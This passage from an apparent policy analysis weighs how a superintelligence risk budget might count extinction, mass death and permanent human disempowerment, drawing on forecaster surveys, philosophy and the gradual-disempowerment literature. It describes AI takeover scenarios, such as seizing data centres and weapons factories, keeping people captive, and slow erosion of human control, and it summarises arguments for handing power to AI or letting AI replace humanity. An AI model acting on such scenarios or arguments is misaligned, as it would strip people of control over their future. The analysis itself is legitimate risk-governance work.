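Levin puts expected deaths after a takeover at about 89% of people. He doesn't show the calculation, but we get the same figure if the first two groups are the takeovers and the middle group loses half its people on average: (29 + 4) / 37 = 0.89. On this reading, he gives almost no weight to a takeover that leaves nearly everyone alive, a case that matters a great deal to Greenblatt.

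Levin's argument about resistance is a good reason to doubt that billions would die by accident while the rest survived. The airliner comparison is weaker, because the number of deaths in a crash depends on speed and angle, whereas an AI that had already won could choose whether to keep people alive. His first group cannot be placed on the tree because it combines extinction with a small captive population, which is a form of AI rule.

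### Surveys of experts and forecasters

A tournament in 2022 asked separately about extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, and a lesser catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the participants as experts on existential risk and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. The medians for AI experts were 12% and 3%.

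Counting the lesser catastrophe multiplies the estimated risk by four for the experts and by nearly six for the superforecasters. But the lesser catastrophe does not correspond to any branch of the tree. After a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors might live under AI rule or a dictatorship, or they might rebuild and govern themselves freely. Both questions measure deaths, so a bloodless takeover would not count under either.

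The institute now runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, on the survey of April and May 2026, reported that both groups expected AI to have more impact than they had expected in summer 2025. The next survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about the death of more than 10% of the world's population from any cause, and about a disaster of that size directly caused by AI. Asking both questions distinguishes the danger of AI from other dangers that would remain under a ban. The panel also made forecasts about democratic backsliding in the ten largest economies. Backsliding is closer to rule by a few than a death toll is, but it is a much wider category, since countries can recover from it.

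AI Impacts runs the most widely quoted survey of AI researchers. It published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10% responded, and 1,580 people remained in the analysis. The median answer to the main question on extreme risk was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania adds in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher.

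Those figures cover more than extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the question from the 2023 round, which asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This includes everyone dying and at least some forms of AI rule. Respondents must decide which forms of disempowerment are as severe as extinction. Two researchers might both expect a 1% chance of extinction and a 15% chance that people live on comfortably without power. If only one of them considers that life as bad as extinction, that researcher would answer 16% and the other 1%. Both would probably exclude most dictatorships, since some humans would still be in charge.

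Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 round of the survey partly for how it framed this question. According to Portfolio, the organisers warn that even experts may forecast such things badly. The sample probably also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to.

In another part of the 2024 survey, respondents rated how worrying they found various scenarios for the next thirty years. Around 70% reported substantial or extreme concern about authoritarian regimes using AI to control their populations, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. These ratings don't measure probability, and an authoritarian regime may not last. But they suggest that many researchers take abuse by human rulers at least as seriously as loss of control, although the survey's best-known number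 hardly covers such abuse.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports expert estimates from late 2025 for the concentration of power and 23 other risks. The 272 experts used the Delphi method, in which participants rate risks anonymously, see how the others reasoned and revise their ratings. They judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if current practice continued. Five risks, including the concentration of power, stayed above 10% even with practical safety measures.

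The study's threshold for catastrophe was low by the standards of a risk budget. More than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses would meet it, and so would civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A rigged election in one large country might meet it without giving anyone permanent control, so the study doesn't show that permanent rule by a few is more than 10% likely. The 24 risks also overlap, so adding up their probabilities would overstate the total risk.

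### Evidence from precedent

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* bases its estimates on past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI, rather than on people's opinions. For each reference class of such events, it estimates the chance of human extinction, the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, or both.

In one class, a much more intelligent species appears among less intelligent ones. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans arrived. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and as far as he knows the others have not driven any species to extinction. Dividing that half by eight gives about 6% per species, and dividing it by 450, the number of primate species, gives 0.1%. The answer depends heavily on which animals count as intelligent newcomers, and he presents these figures as a starting point for judgement.

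Other classes include asteroids and engineered diseases, earlier inventions that people feared, faulty consumer products, and the power of governments and companies over individuals. Averaging across the classes, he put the chance of extinction by 2070 between 0.03% and 4%, depending on the averaging method. He put the chance of AI control of resources between 16% and 26%. He thinks the full existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, lies between the two ranges.

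This supports Greenblatt's view that AI could gain power over people more easily than it could wipe them out. But the numbers for resources are shares, not probabilities. If AI were certain to control a fifth of the economy and people controlled the rest, the share would be 20% and there would be no takeover. Freitas-Groff also points out that AI control could in theory increase human potential. His 16% is probably too low, because there seems to be an error in one of the averages behind it. He gives AI's average forecast share of the economy as 30.5%, which is impossible if the lowest figure he averaged was 34.3%.

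### The estimates on the tree

The table shows how little of this evidence concerns a single end state.

| Estimate | Figure | End states covered |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, takeover | 22% | AI rule, and everyone dead where a takeover is the cause |
| Christiano, most humans dead | 20% | Everyone dead, and parts of the other branches |
| Christiano, irreversible damage | 46% | All four bad end states |
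| Greenblatt in Redwood Research's notes, extinction | 25%, given a takeover | Everyone dead |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts on extinction by 2100 | 3% | Everyone dead, or fewer than 5,000 survivors |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts on catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | Everyone dead, and parts of the other branches |
| AI Impacts survey, as Portfolio reports it | 10% | Everyone dead, and AI rule if severe enough |
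| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, power centralisation by 2030 | Over 10% | Part of rule by a few, and much temporary harm |
| Freitas-Groff, extinction by 2070 | 0.03–4% | Everyone dead |

None of these estimates is for fixed bad values alone, and none is for astronomical suffering. Greenblatt mentions outcomes worse than death, for example if an AI used people as hostages in a threat, but gives no separate estimate for them. A regulator who wanted to count either outcome would have to commission new forecasts.

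### Why the numbers differ so much

Some of the disagreement between estimates comes from wording. Christiano's total rises from 20% to 46% when it covers all irreversible damage and not only mass death. Press coverage often mixes these categories. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction alongside the 25% that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave for things going "really, really badly". It is unclear which outcomes Amodei's number covers.

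Academic work can have the same problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a 15% risk of catastrophe in a model of whether countries would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. It justifies this figure by noting that median forecasts of total extinction are often around 5%, that 38–51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extreme disasters, and that an earlier survey found a 31% risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes. These figures come from different questions, and the 38–51% is a share of researchers, not a probability. The 5% also matches the median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

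The period a limit covers matters at least as much. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians for the same years were 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.13%. A limit that applied only until 2030 would miss nearly all the risk these forecasters expected this century.

Some estimates also depend on what people do about the risk. Christiano assumed realistic efforts to prevent a takeover when he gave his 22% estimate. Asked in 2023 about a world without such efforts, he suggested about 50% for takeover by human-built systems alone, compared with his earlier 15% for those systems. His statements of September 2026 are mostly conditional. Axios quotes him as expecting that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it "without more robust alignment", and that most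 people could then die. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he also sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Neither statement includes a number to replace his 22%.

A risk budget needs an estimate of the probability of disaster if developers build superintelligence with all the planned safeguards in place. Most published estimates are instead for the world that forecasters expect, which may include bans, delays or careless developers. A low published estimate might reflect an expectation that governments will keep the ban, in which case it would not be a reason to lift the ban.

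Correcting for these differences does not always bring estimates closer. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares three personal estimates of extinction risk from researchers who have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% within ten years. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure would be higher over Hubinger's ten years, so putting both on the same timescale widens the gap. Williams's assumption that nobody intervenes may explain some of the gap.

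Estimates also vary greatly with who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of an audience at Harvard that used a lightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. Besides the change in wording, the surveys were two years apart, and the Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk. The 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was far larger, with 2,778 respondents, but they had also chosen to answer.

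People can disagree widely even when they are given the same question and the same deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 forecasters and experts worked through their differences. Those worried about AI put the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. A regulator that specifies the event, the period and the safeguards in a risk budget will still have to decide whose estimates to use.

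## Should the budget count human extinction alone?

A risk budget could count only human extinction. Arthur Compton's supposed limit for the atomic bomb counted only the end of the world, and several of the best-known public warnings about AI mention only extinction. A regulator who took this approach would need one forecast instead of five and would not have to weight different outcomes.

### The case for a one-item list

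Extinction needs less interpretation than the other outcomes because it means that no humans are left alive. To decide whether humanity has lost "meaningful influence", an official has to judge how much influence people had before and how much of it mattered.

Counting extinction alone also makes the budget harder to abuse. If the budget included vague harms, a government that wanted to keep a ban for other reasons could describe mass unemployment, the decline of religion or the spread of a foreign culture as the loss of humanity's future, and the ban might never end. Nobody could plausibly describe any of those changes as human extinction.

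People with opposed values can also agree that killing everyone would be terrible, because they don't want to die along with everyone they know. They may still disagree about other outcomes. A socialist and a libertarian may never agree on which governments are oppressive, and a Catholic and an atheist will disagree about which values would be disastrous to make permanent.

Campaigners have used this agreement well. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three competing companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The campaign group ControlAI has since taken the message to politicians. The British version of its *Campaign Statement* opens with the risk of extinction, and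 its supporters range from John McDonnell on the left of the Labour Party to the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the group reported 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, sixteen months after it began contacting parliamentarians, and its outreach had been followed by two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment in the Commons. The Canadian version of the statement also cites extinction and asks the government to negotiate an international prohibition on superintelligence.

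Some writers think extinction should override every other concern. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) wrote that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". The essay *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that a society that finds good reasons to risk extinction once will find good reasons to do it again, so its chance of surviving every gamble shrinks towards zero. The essay compares this to playing a hundred rounds of Russian roulette for a million dollars a round. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving them all is about one in 80 million. One reader objected that a safe superintelligence could put an end to later gambles.

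These are good reasons to count extinction, but not to exclude everything else. The argument about repetition applies to any irreversible outcome, including a permanent dictatorship. The essay also accepts, as an exception to its own rule, that a risk of extinction might be worth taking to avoid a worse fate, such as the kind of oppressive world government George Orwell described. An outcome bad enough to justify risking everyone's life can hardly have a severity weight of zero.

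### Definition and agreement in hard cases

Extinction is hard to define. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, distinguishes at least six types in a passage quoted in *They might turn me into a luddite at this rate* (2023). These include "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out forever, and "final extinction", in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds no clear agreement among philosophers even on what "humanity" means.

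Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes a future with no human bodies but billions of minds, descended from scans of human brains, running on computers. He thinks that whether humanity has survived in this future depends on why we wanted it to survive. For people who want to conserve what already exists, the question is how closely the new minds resemble ours. Those who care about which values govern the future may accept very alien descendants, provided that each change happened for good reasons. A definition that makes an exception for successors "that humans chose to become" is closer to the second view.

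Another difficulty is that the survivors may be too few to have the genetic diversity a population needs to last. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) gives estimates of the minimum number needed that range from 150 to 40,000 people. If a thousand people are alive in a bunker, extinction has not happened, but it may already be unavoidable. The 2022 forecasting tournament dealt with this by setting its threshold for extinction at 5,000 survivors.

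A regulator could settle most of these cases with a page of definitions. Doing the same for disempowerment or lock-in would be much harder, so the claim that extinction is easy to define is mostly right.

The claim of universal agreement has weaker support. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China how they would regard human extinction within the next hundred years. In each of three samples, between 66% and 70% said it would be bad, which is a large majority but no larger than those on many political questions. Between 21% and 27% said it would be neither good nor bad, and between 6% and 9% said it would be good.

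More people probably agree that killing everyone would be bad than that the absence of people afterwards would be. Torres separates "Going Extinct", the process of dying out, from "Being Extinct", the state that follows. Nearly everyone, including most of those who think the world would be better without us, thinks the process would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short. But they would also condemn a disaster that killed 99% of humanity, so their agreement is no reason to count extinction alone.

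Campaigners also sometimes use "extinction" loosely. ControlAI's *Extinction from AI* insists that experts mean the death of everyone on Earth, but then describes the end result of the race as "complete loss of human control". PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* refers to "existential / extinction dangers" as if they were the same. The signatories of the 2023 statement compared extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which are far more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. The word's political success is therefore weak evidence that the people who use it want a regulator to ignore every other bad outcome.

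The message also doesn't seem to make extinction the public's first concern. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rank eight social goals, and reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. American participants gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction this century, and thought it would have to reach 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority.

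### How a project could pass by sparing people's lives

The most serious problem with a one-item list is that developers could satisfy it without keeping control of their systems. Ignoring other routes to extinction, the risk is

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(everyone dies, given takeover).

A developer can lower the risk of extinction by making a takeover less likely or by making it less deadly. A regulator who counts only extinction has to treat the two improvements as equally good.

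This example compares two hypothetical designs, with numbers chosen for illustration. In the well-controlled design, a takeover is very unlikely but would have a 25% chance of killing everyone, which is Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for takeovers in general. The gentle design is under much weaker control, but its developers have given it a strong aversion to killing people.

| | Well-controlled design | Gentle design |
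|---|---|---|
| Chance of takeover | 0.4% | 10% |
| Chance that everyone dies, given takeover | 25% | 1% |
| Risk of extinction | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk of a takeover that leaves people alive | 0.3% | 9.9% |

If the threshold for extinction is 0.2%, both designs pass with the same score. Yet the gentle design is 25 times as likely to take power from humanity, and 33 times as likely to take power and leave people alive. If the budget counted every takeover in full, the well-controlled design would score 0.4% and the gentle one 10%.

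Sparing people might also take very few resources, as Greenblatt argues in the Redwood Research notes, but the ways that take the fewest are grim. An AI could destroy the biosphere while keeping humans alive in a shelter, or keep them only as software, which might take about a trillionth of its eventual resources. An AI that cared very slightly about human survival could therefore choose the option that used the least. If the budget counted only extinction, a few thousand captives in a bunker would count the same as a free and prosperous civilisation.

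One reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that developers who could make an AI value human lives would also have prevented the takeover, in which case few designs would resemble the gentle one. Others expect a takeover to kill everyone anyway. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted the treaty against superintelligence, says in *The Problem* that its research leadership would put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. Someone who believes that a takeover would almost always lead to extinction can count extinction alone and miss very little, which may be why the institute's draft treaty treats survival as the test. But a regulator would have to be confident of that forecast before relying on it. Even if the forecast is right, adding takeover to the list barely changes the total, so including it has almost no downside.

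### What makes extinction bad?

Whether the budget should treat extinction as its own category depends on why extinction would be bad. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to disagree. His reason was that only the war that kills everyone would destroy humanity's whole future.

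This follows naturally from a total view, on which one world is better than another if it contains more total well-being, including that of people who do not exist yet. Torres cites estimates that our galaxy alone could hold 10⁴⁵ digital people per century. Even if the future would otherwise contain only 10¹⁶ equally good lives, a disaster that killed 99% of the eight billion people alive today, followed by a full recovery, would be less than a millionth as bad as extinction. A total view can therefore justify leaving recoverable mass death off the list, but not permanent disempowerment, which might also destroy most of the future's well-being.

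People who hold person-affecting views reject this reasoning. They think an outcome can only be bad if it is bad for particular people, and nobody suffers from never having been born. On this view, extinction is as bad as eight billion deaths. Killing 99% of people would have a severity weight of 0.99, and killing the last 1% would add no more than killing any other 1%. The philosopher Jan Narveson accepted that if everyone freely decided to have no children, our disappearance would not be bad at all. Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject. If extinction did not harm anyone's interests against their will, nobody alive would have grounds to reject a principle permitting it.

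Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that future people could have a claim on us. They borrow Parfit's idea that coming into existence can be good for a person without being better for that person than never existing. A future person's claim may be weaker than an existing person's claim to be helped. If Beard and Kaczmarek are right, extinction is worse than the deaths it involves, but how much worse is unclear.

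Person-affecting views can sometimes support a looser budget. Someone who counts only people now alive might accept a large risk of death for a chance to cure ageing, a trade-off that Nick Bostrom modelled in 2026. But these views do not support counting extinction alone, because captivity and tyranny also harm particular people.

Other reasons for fearing extinction have little to do with adding up well-being. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they would live out their normal lives but an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after they died. He thought many of them would lose interest in much of what they do, such as seeking a cure for cancer or campaigning for political reform, because these projects get much of their point from people who come later. Johann Frick, whose view Mogensen discusses, argues that humanity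 is worth preserving for its own sake because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, much as we might preserve a great painting without wanting as many paintings as possible.

Mogensen is not convinced that Frick's argument settles the matter. He points out that humans are also capable of profound evil, and cites Robert Nozick's remark that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would not be "a special tragedy". He also finds it hard to combine Frick's argument with the belief that adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse. On some versions of that belief, adding happy people can cancel out other goods, which might include the value of humanity's survival.

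Scheffler's and Frick's reasons to avoid extinction largely apply to captivity too. If an AI kept a few thousand people captive, the species would survive, but those people would not be carrying on projects such as curing cancer or reforming society, and they might never use the capacities that Frick thinks make humanity valuable.

Greaves adds that philosophers dispute whether early extinction would be bad at all. Besides those with person-affecting views, she mentions people who give priority to preventing suffering and people who think humans harm animals so much that the world would be better off without us. But she expects these people to count some other disasters, such as a permanent totalitarian takeover, as existential catastrophes. They might think the case for including extinction in the budget is weaker than the case for including those other disasters.

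Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's comparison on the public, replacing 99% with 80%. They asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, the death of 80% of people, and the death of everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference between the first and second or between the second and third was greater. Only 23% of these British participants, and 19% of the Americans, chose the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying. When the researchers reminded people that survivors could rebuild and have a long future, the British figure rose to 50%. When they described that future as a utopia, it rose to 77%.

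In another version, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. The British figure rose to 47%, which suggests that concern for the victims normally keeps people from thinking about the future. The rise in the American sample was smaller and not statistically significant. People who worked on reducing existential risk consistently agreed with Parfit. A budget written by such specialists could therefore give near-extinction far less weight than most of the public would.

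### Would replacement by AI count?

Greaves's impartial view allows for replacement by intelligent, sentient successors. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, Shiller argues that we should seek it. Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the lives of future generations for a small gain to ourselves, even if our choice also determines who those people are. Shiller sees no clear difference between that and refusing to improve future lives greatly when that would take only a small sacrifice from us. He concludes that if we could build artificial beings who lived much better lives than humans with the same resources, the decent thing would be to let them take our place.

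He would not force this on anyone. Humanity would dwindle over several generations while people lived in comfort, and anyone who wanted natural children could still have them. He also assumes, without trying to prove it, that artificial minds can be conscious.

The essay *Why I am not a successionist* objects on the basis of loyalty. It compares replacing humanity to sterilising or killing one's own family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and rejects both. Shiller would call this loyalty an understandable attachment that does not justify much. He may be right about what is best impartially, but a government acts for its own citizens and doesn't need an impartial argument to protect them from being replaced.

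In practice, neither position is a reason to relax a risk limit. A hostile takeover would not meet Shiller's condition of consent. Nobody can yet check whether an AI system is conscious, so a regulator could not rely on the successors' happiness to make up for the loss. The budget can therefore keep its exception for successors that humans chose to become. A replacement that most people choose and some refuse remains a difficult case.

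### Counting mass death instead

A regulator could keep the budget focused on survival but have it count any disaster that killed a large share of humanity, such as a plague that killed 99% of people. This would fit the view of most participants in the experiments by Schubert and colleagues that most of the harm was done before the last people died.

The regulator would then need to choose a threshold. The 2022 tournament used the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, and Paul Christiano used the death of half of humanity. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would set the threshold at the point where civilisation could no longer recover, but nobody knows where that is.

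The choice matters more for some forecasters than for others. *John Clark Levin's Shortform* gives only an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, so moving the death threshold within that range could change the estimate by at most 8 percentage points. The threshold matters a great deal for the tournament's AI experts, who gave a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity four times the probability of extinction.

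Counting disasters less severe than extinction also raises the baseline risk without advanced AI. A reader of *On extinction risk over time and AI* thought the risk of literal extinction without advanced AI was "vanishingly small", though other disasters might set civilisation back by millennia. A superintelligence that prevented nuclear war would get almost no credit for it if only extinction counts, but could get a lot if mass death counts too.

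Any fixed threshold for deaths excludes disasters that fall just short of it. With a threshold of 10% of humanity, a disaster that killed 9%, over 700 million people, would not count at all. The regulator could avoid this by limiting the expected share of people killed instead.

That rule would make the gentle design look even better. If it kills nobody except in the 1% of takeovers that kill everyone, the expected share of humanity killed is 0.1% (10% × 1%). For the well-controlled design, Greenblatt's estimate that an average takeover kills half of humanity gives 0.2% (0.4% × 50%). The gentle design would look twice as safe, although it is 25 times as likely to seize power. A regulator who thinks the well-controlled design is safer has to count something other than deaths.

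## Does permanent disempowerment count when people survive?

A regulator can tell the gentle design from the well-controlled one by counting loss of power as a bad outcome, whether or not anyone dies. Deciding how much weight to give that loss is hard, because the people who suffer it might be healthy, rich and content.

"Disempowerment" can mean several things. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates power over other agents from power to do things, and asks under what conditions a gain in power by AI systems would become a loss for humans. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises the three forms he describes. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key part in deciding humanity's future. A prosperous population that nobody coerces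 could still be disenfranchised, and disenfranchisement is the closest of the three to what "permanent disempowerment" means in a risk budget.

### Three routes to AI rule

In a sudden takeover, AI systems might seize the world's data centres, communications and weapons factories within a week, then leave people undisturbed in their homes. Everyone would know the date humanity lost power. By Ryan Greenblatt's estimates, most takeovers would leave at least some people alive.

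People could lose influence slowly, without any AI system seizing power. Companies, governments and individuals would hand over one task after another because machines do the work better or more cheaply, until people no longer decided anything important.

In a deliberate handover, people choose to put AI in charge. An essay from the research group Forethought argues for this on the grounds that we should expect AI systems to make much better decisions than we do on a range of important subjects. It favours systems that revise their values in response to careful philosophy over systems that keep some version of current human values fixed. Its author worries about a different handover, in which amoral, profit-maximising AI systems take control of most of the world's resources.

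*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* also considers accepting disempowerment and planning for a future that is still good for humans. Its author thinks that this is possible but very hard, and that the chances look especially bad when people lose control without meaning to.

### How people could lose influence slowly

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start by asking why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting. But these systems also depend on human labour and thought, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

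Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. American consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If AI systems did the work, wages would stop being the main source of income, and households would lose much of their influence over what firms produce. Competition would push firms to use AI this way, since a company that waited for humans to check every decision would lose to one that didn't. People would also stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, giving employers even more reason to use machines.

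Permanent disempowerment could take two forms. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but lose almost all influence over economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy booms, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Food might become unaffordable even while entertainment and pleasant drugs were almost free.

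Culture has similarly depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems could also create, spread and preserve ideas, an ideology could survive without human followers and that limit would no longer apply. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and mostly harmless example that began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and users can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies with a few lines of text.

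Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and so can give them less attention. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police and soldiers would depend on its citizens even less. It would not need human soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and its surveillance systems might detect a revolt before it began. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", and that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them.

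Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters can't rely on the state to protect them from the economy. When people lose influence over the economy, culture or the state, it becomes harder to keep influence over the other two. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. If the government supports the unemployed with taxes on AI, citizens come to depend on the government just as it stops depending on them. If it restricts harmful AI-made culture, it gains power over what citizens read and believe. Giving voters more direct power would not solve the problem, because a manipulative culture could then influence the state more easily.

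Making each AI system obedient wouldn't stop the process, since every system could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost control. Kulveit and colleagues say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

The mechanism explains how most people would lose power more convincingly than how everyone would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that a small fraction of humans would still own capital and draw a large income from it after wages had disappeared. If a few very rich people commanded obedient machines, humans would still rule. Showing that these owners would lose power too requires a further argument, such as that the machines' goals differ somewhat from theirs or that the owners can't follow what the machines are doing. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI labour would be too fast and complex for humans to oversee. The critic considers this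 kind of scenario possible but is not yet convinced.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios also assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. A severe recession, a war or a popular revolt against automation might interrupt it. A gradual loss of influence gives people more chances to react than a sudden takeover would, but they have to notice what is happening.

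### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a related distinction between two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that existential risk from superintelligence comes from abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society over time "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

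Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos have ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust each other go to war. The world does not recover from the blackout, though it might have without the earlier problems.

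In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the causes build slowly but end in a sudden collapse. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no trigger and could end without a collapse. A risk budget that counted only a final crisis would therefore include her scenario but not theirs.

The wording of existing definitions can cause the same problem. Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord as treating a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", not a combination of events that is bad in sum. A legislature that copied Ord's definition with this restriction might exclude gradual disempowerment, even though such a process destroys as much of humanity's potential as a coup by machines. The "single incident" requirement in the American state laws has a similar effect.

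Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh responds to this objection by pointing out that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. Greater connection explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors would never rebuild, so her hypothesis gives more reason to expect a global disaster than a permanent one.

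### Why survival might be nearly as bad as extinction

One reason to give disempowerment a high weight is that self-government may be valuable in itself. Many people would refuse to live under a kind and competent foreign emperor, even if he made them richer, because they want to make their own laws and mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture with the present situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures are marginal in the states where they live. Human artists and thinkers might likewise flourish while having no effect on the direction of civilisation.

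*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) argues that rule by AI might make little difference to most people in practice, because an ordinary citizen already has no real say over the economy or foreign policy. This is a fair point about individuals, but ordinary citizens belong to groups that do have power. A government that mistreats millions of workers has to fear strikes and lost elections. If humanity as a whole lost power, no group of people would have this kind of power over those who rule them.

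People without power would depend on rulers they could not remove, and good treatment today would not guarantee good treatment later. Suppose the chance that the rulers turn on humanity, or simply stop maintaining what it needs, is only 0.1% a year. The chance that people are still safe after 1,000 years is then 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Human governments also change for the worse, but they have always needed people, which has limited how long they could neglect them. This argument does not apply if the yearly risk is zero, as someone might hold who believes that AI rulers would keep stable, benevolent values.

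Third, even if the quality of life never fell, Kulveit and colleagues would regard relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends. Suppose the value of the future is proportional to the share of the universe's resources devoted to something worthwhile. If people keep a thousandth of those resources and AI systems use the rest for calculations of no value to anyone, the future loses 99.9% of its value. Disempowerment then has a severity weight of 0.999, on a scale where an extinction that leaves nothing of value behind has a weight of 1.

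Both assumptions are disputable. If AI systems lived lives half as valuable as human ones for the same resources, the weight would fall to about 0.5. Someone who cares only about people alive today would give no weight to distant galaxies that those people will never use. For that person, the case depends on self-government and safety.

### Could people live well with a small share of power?

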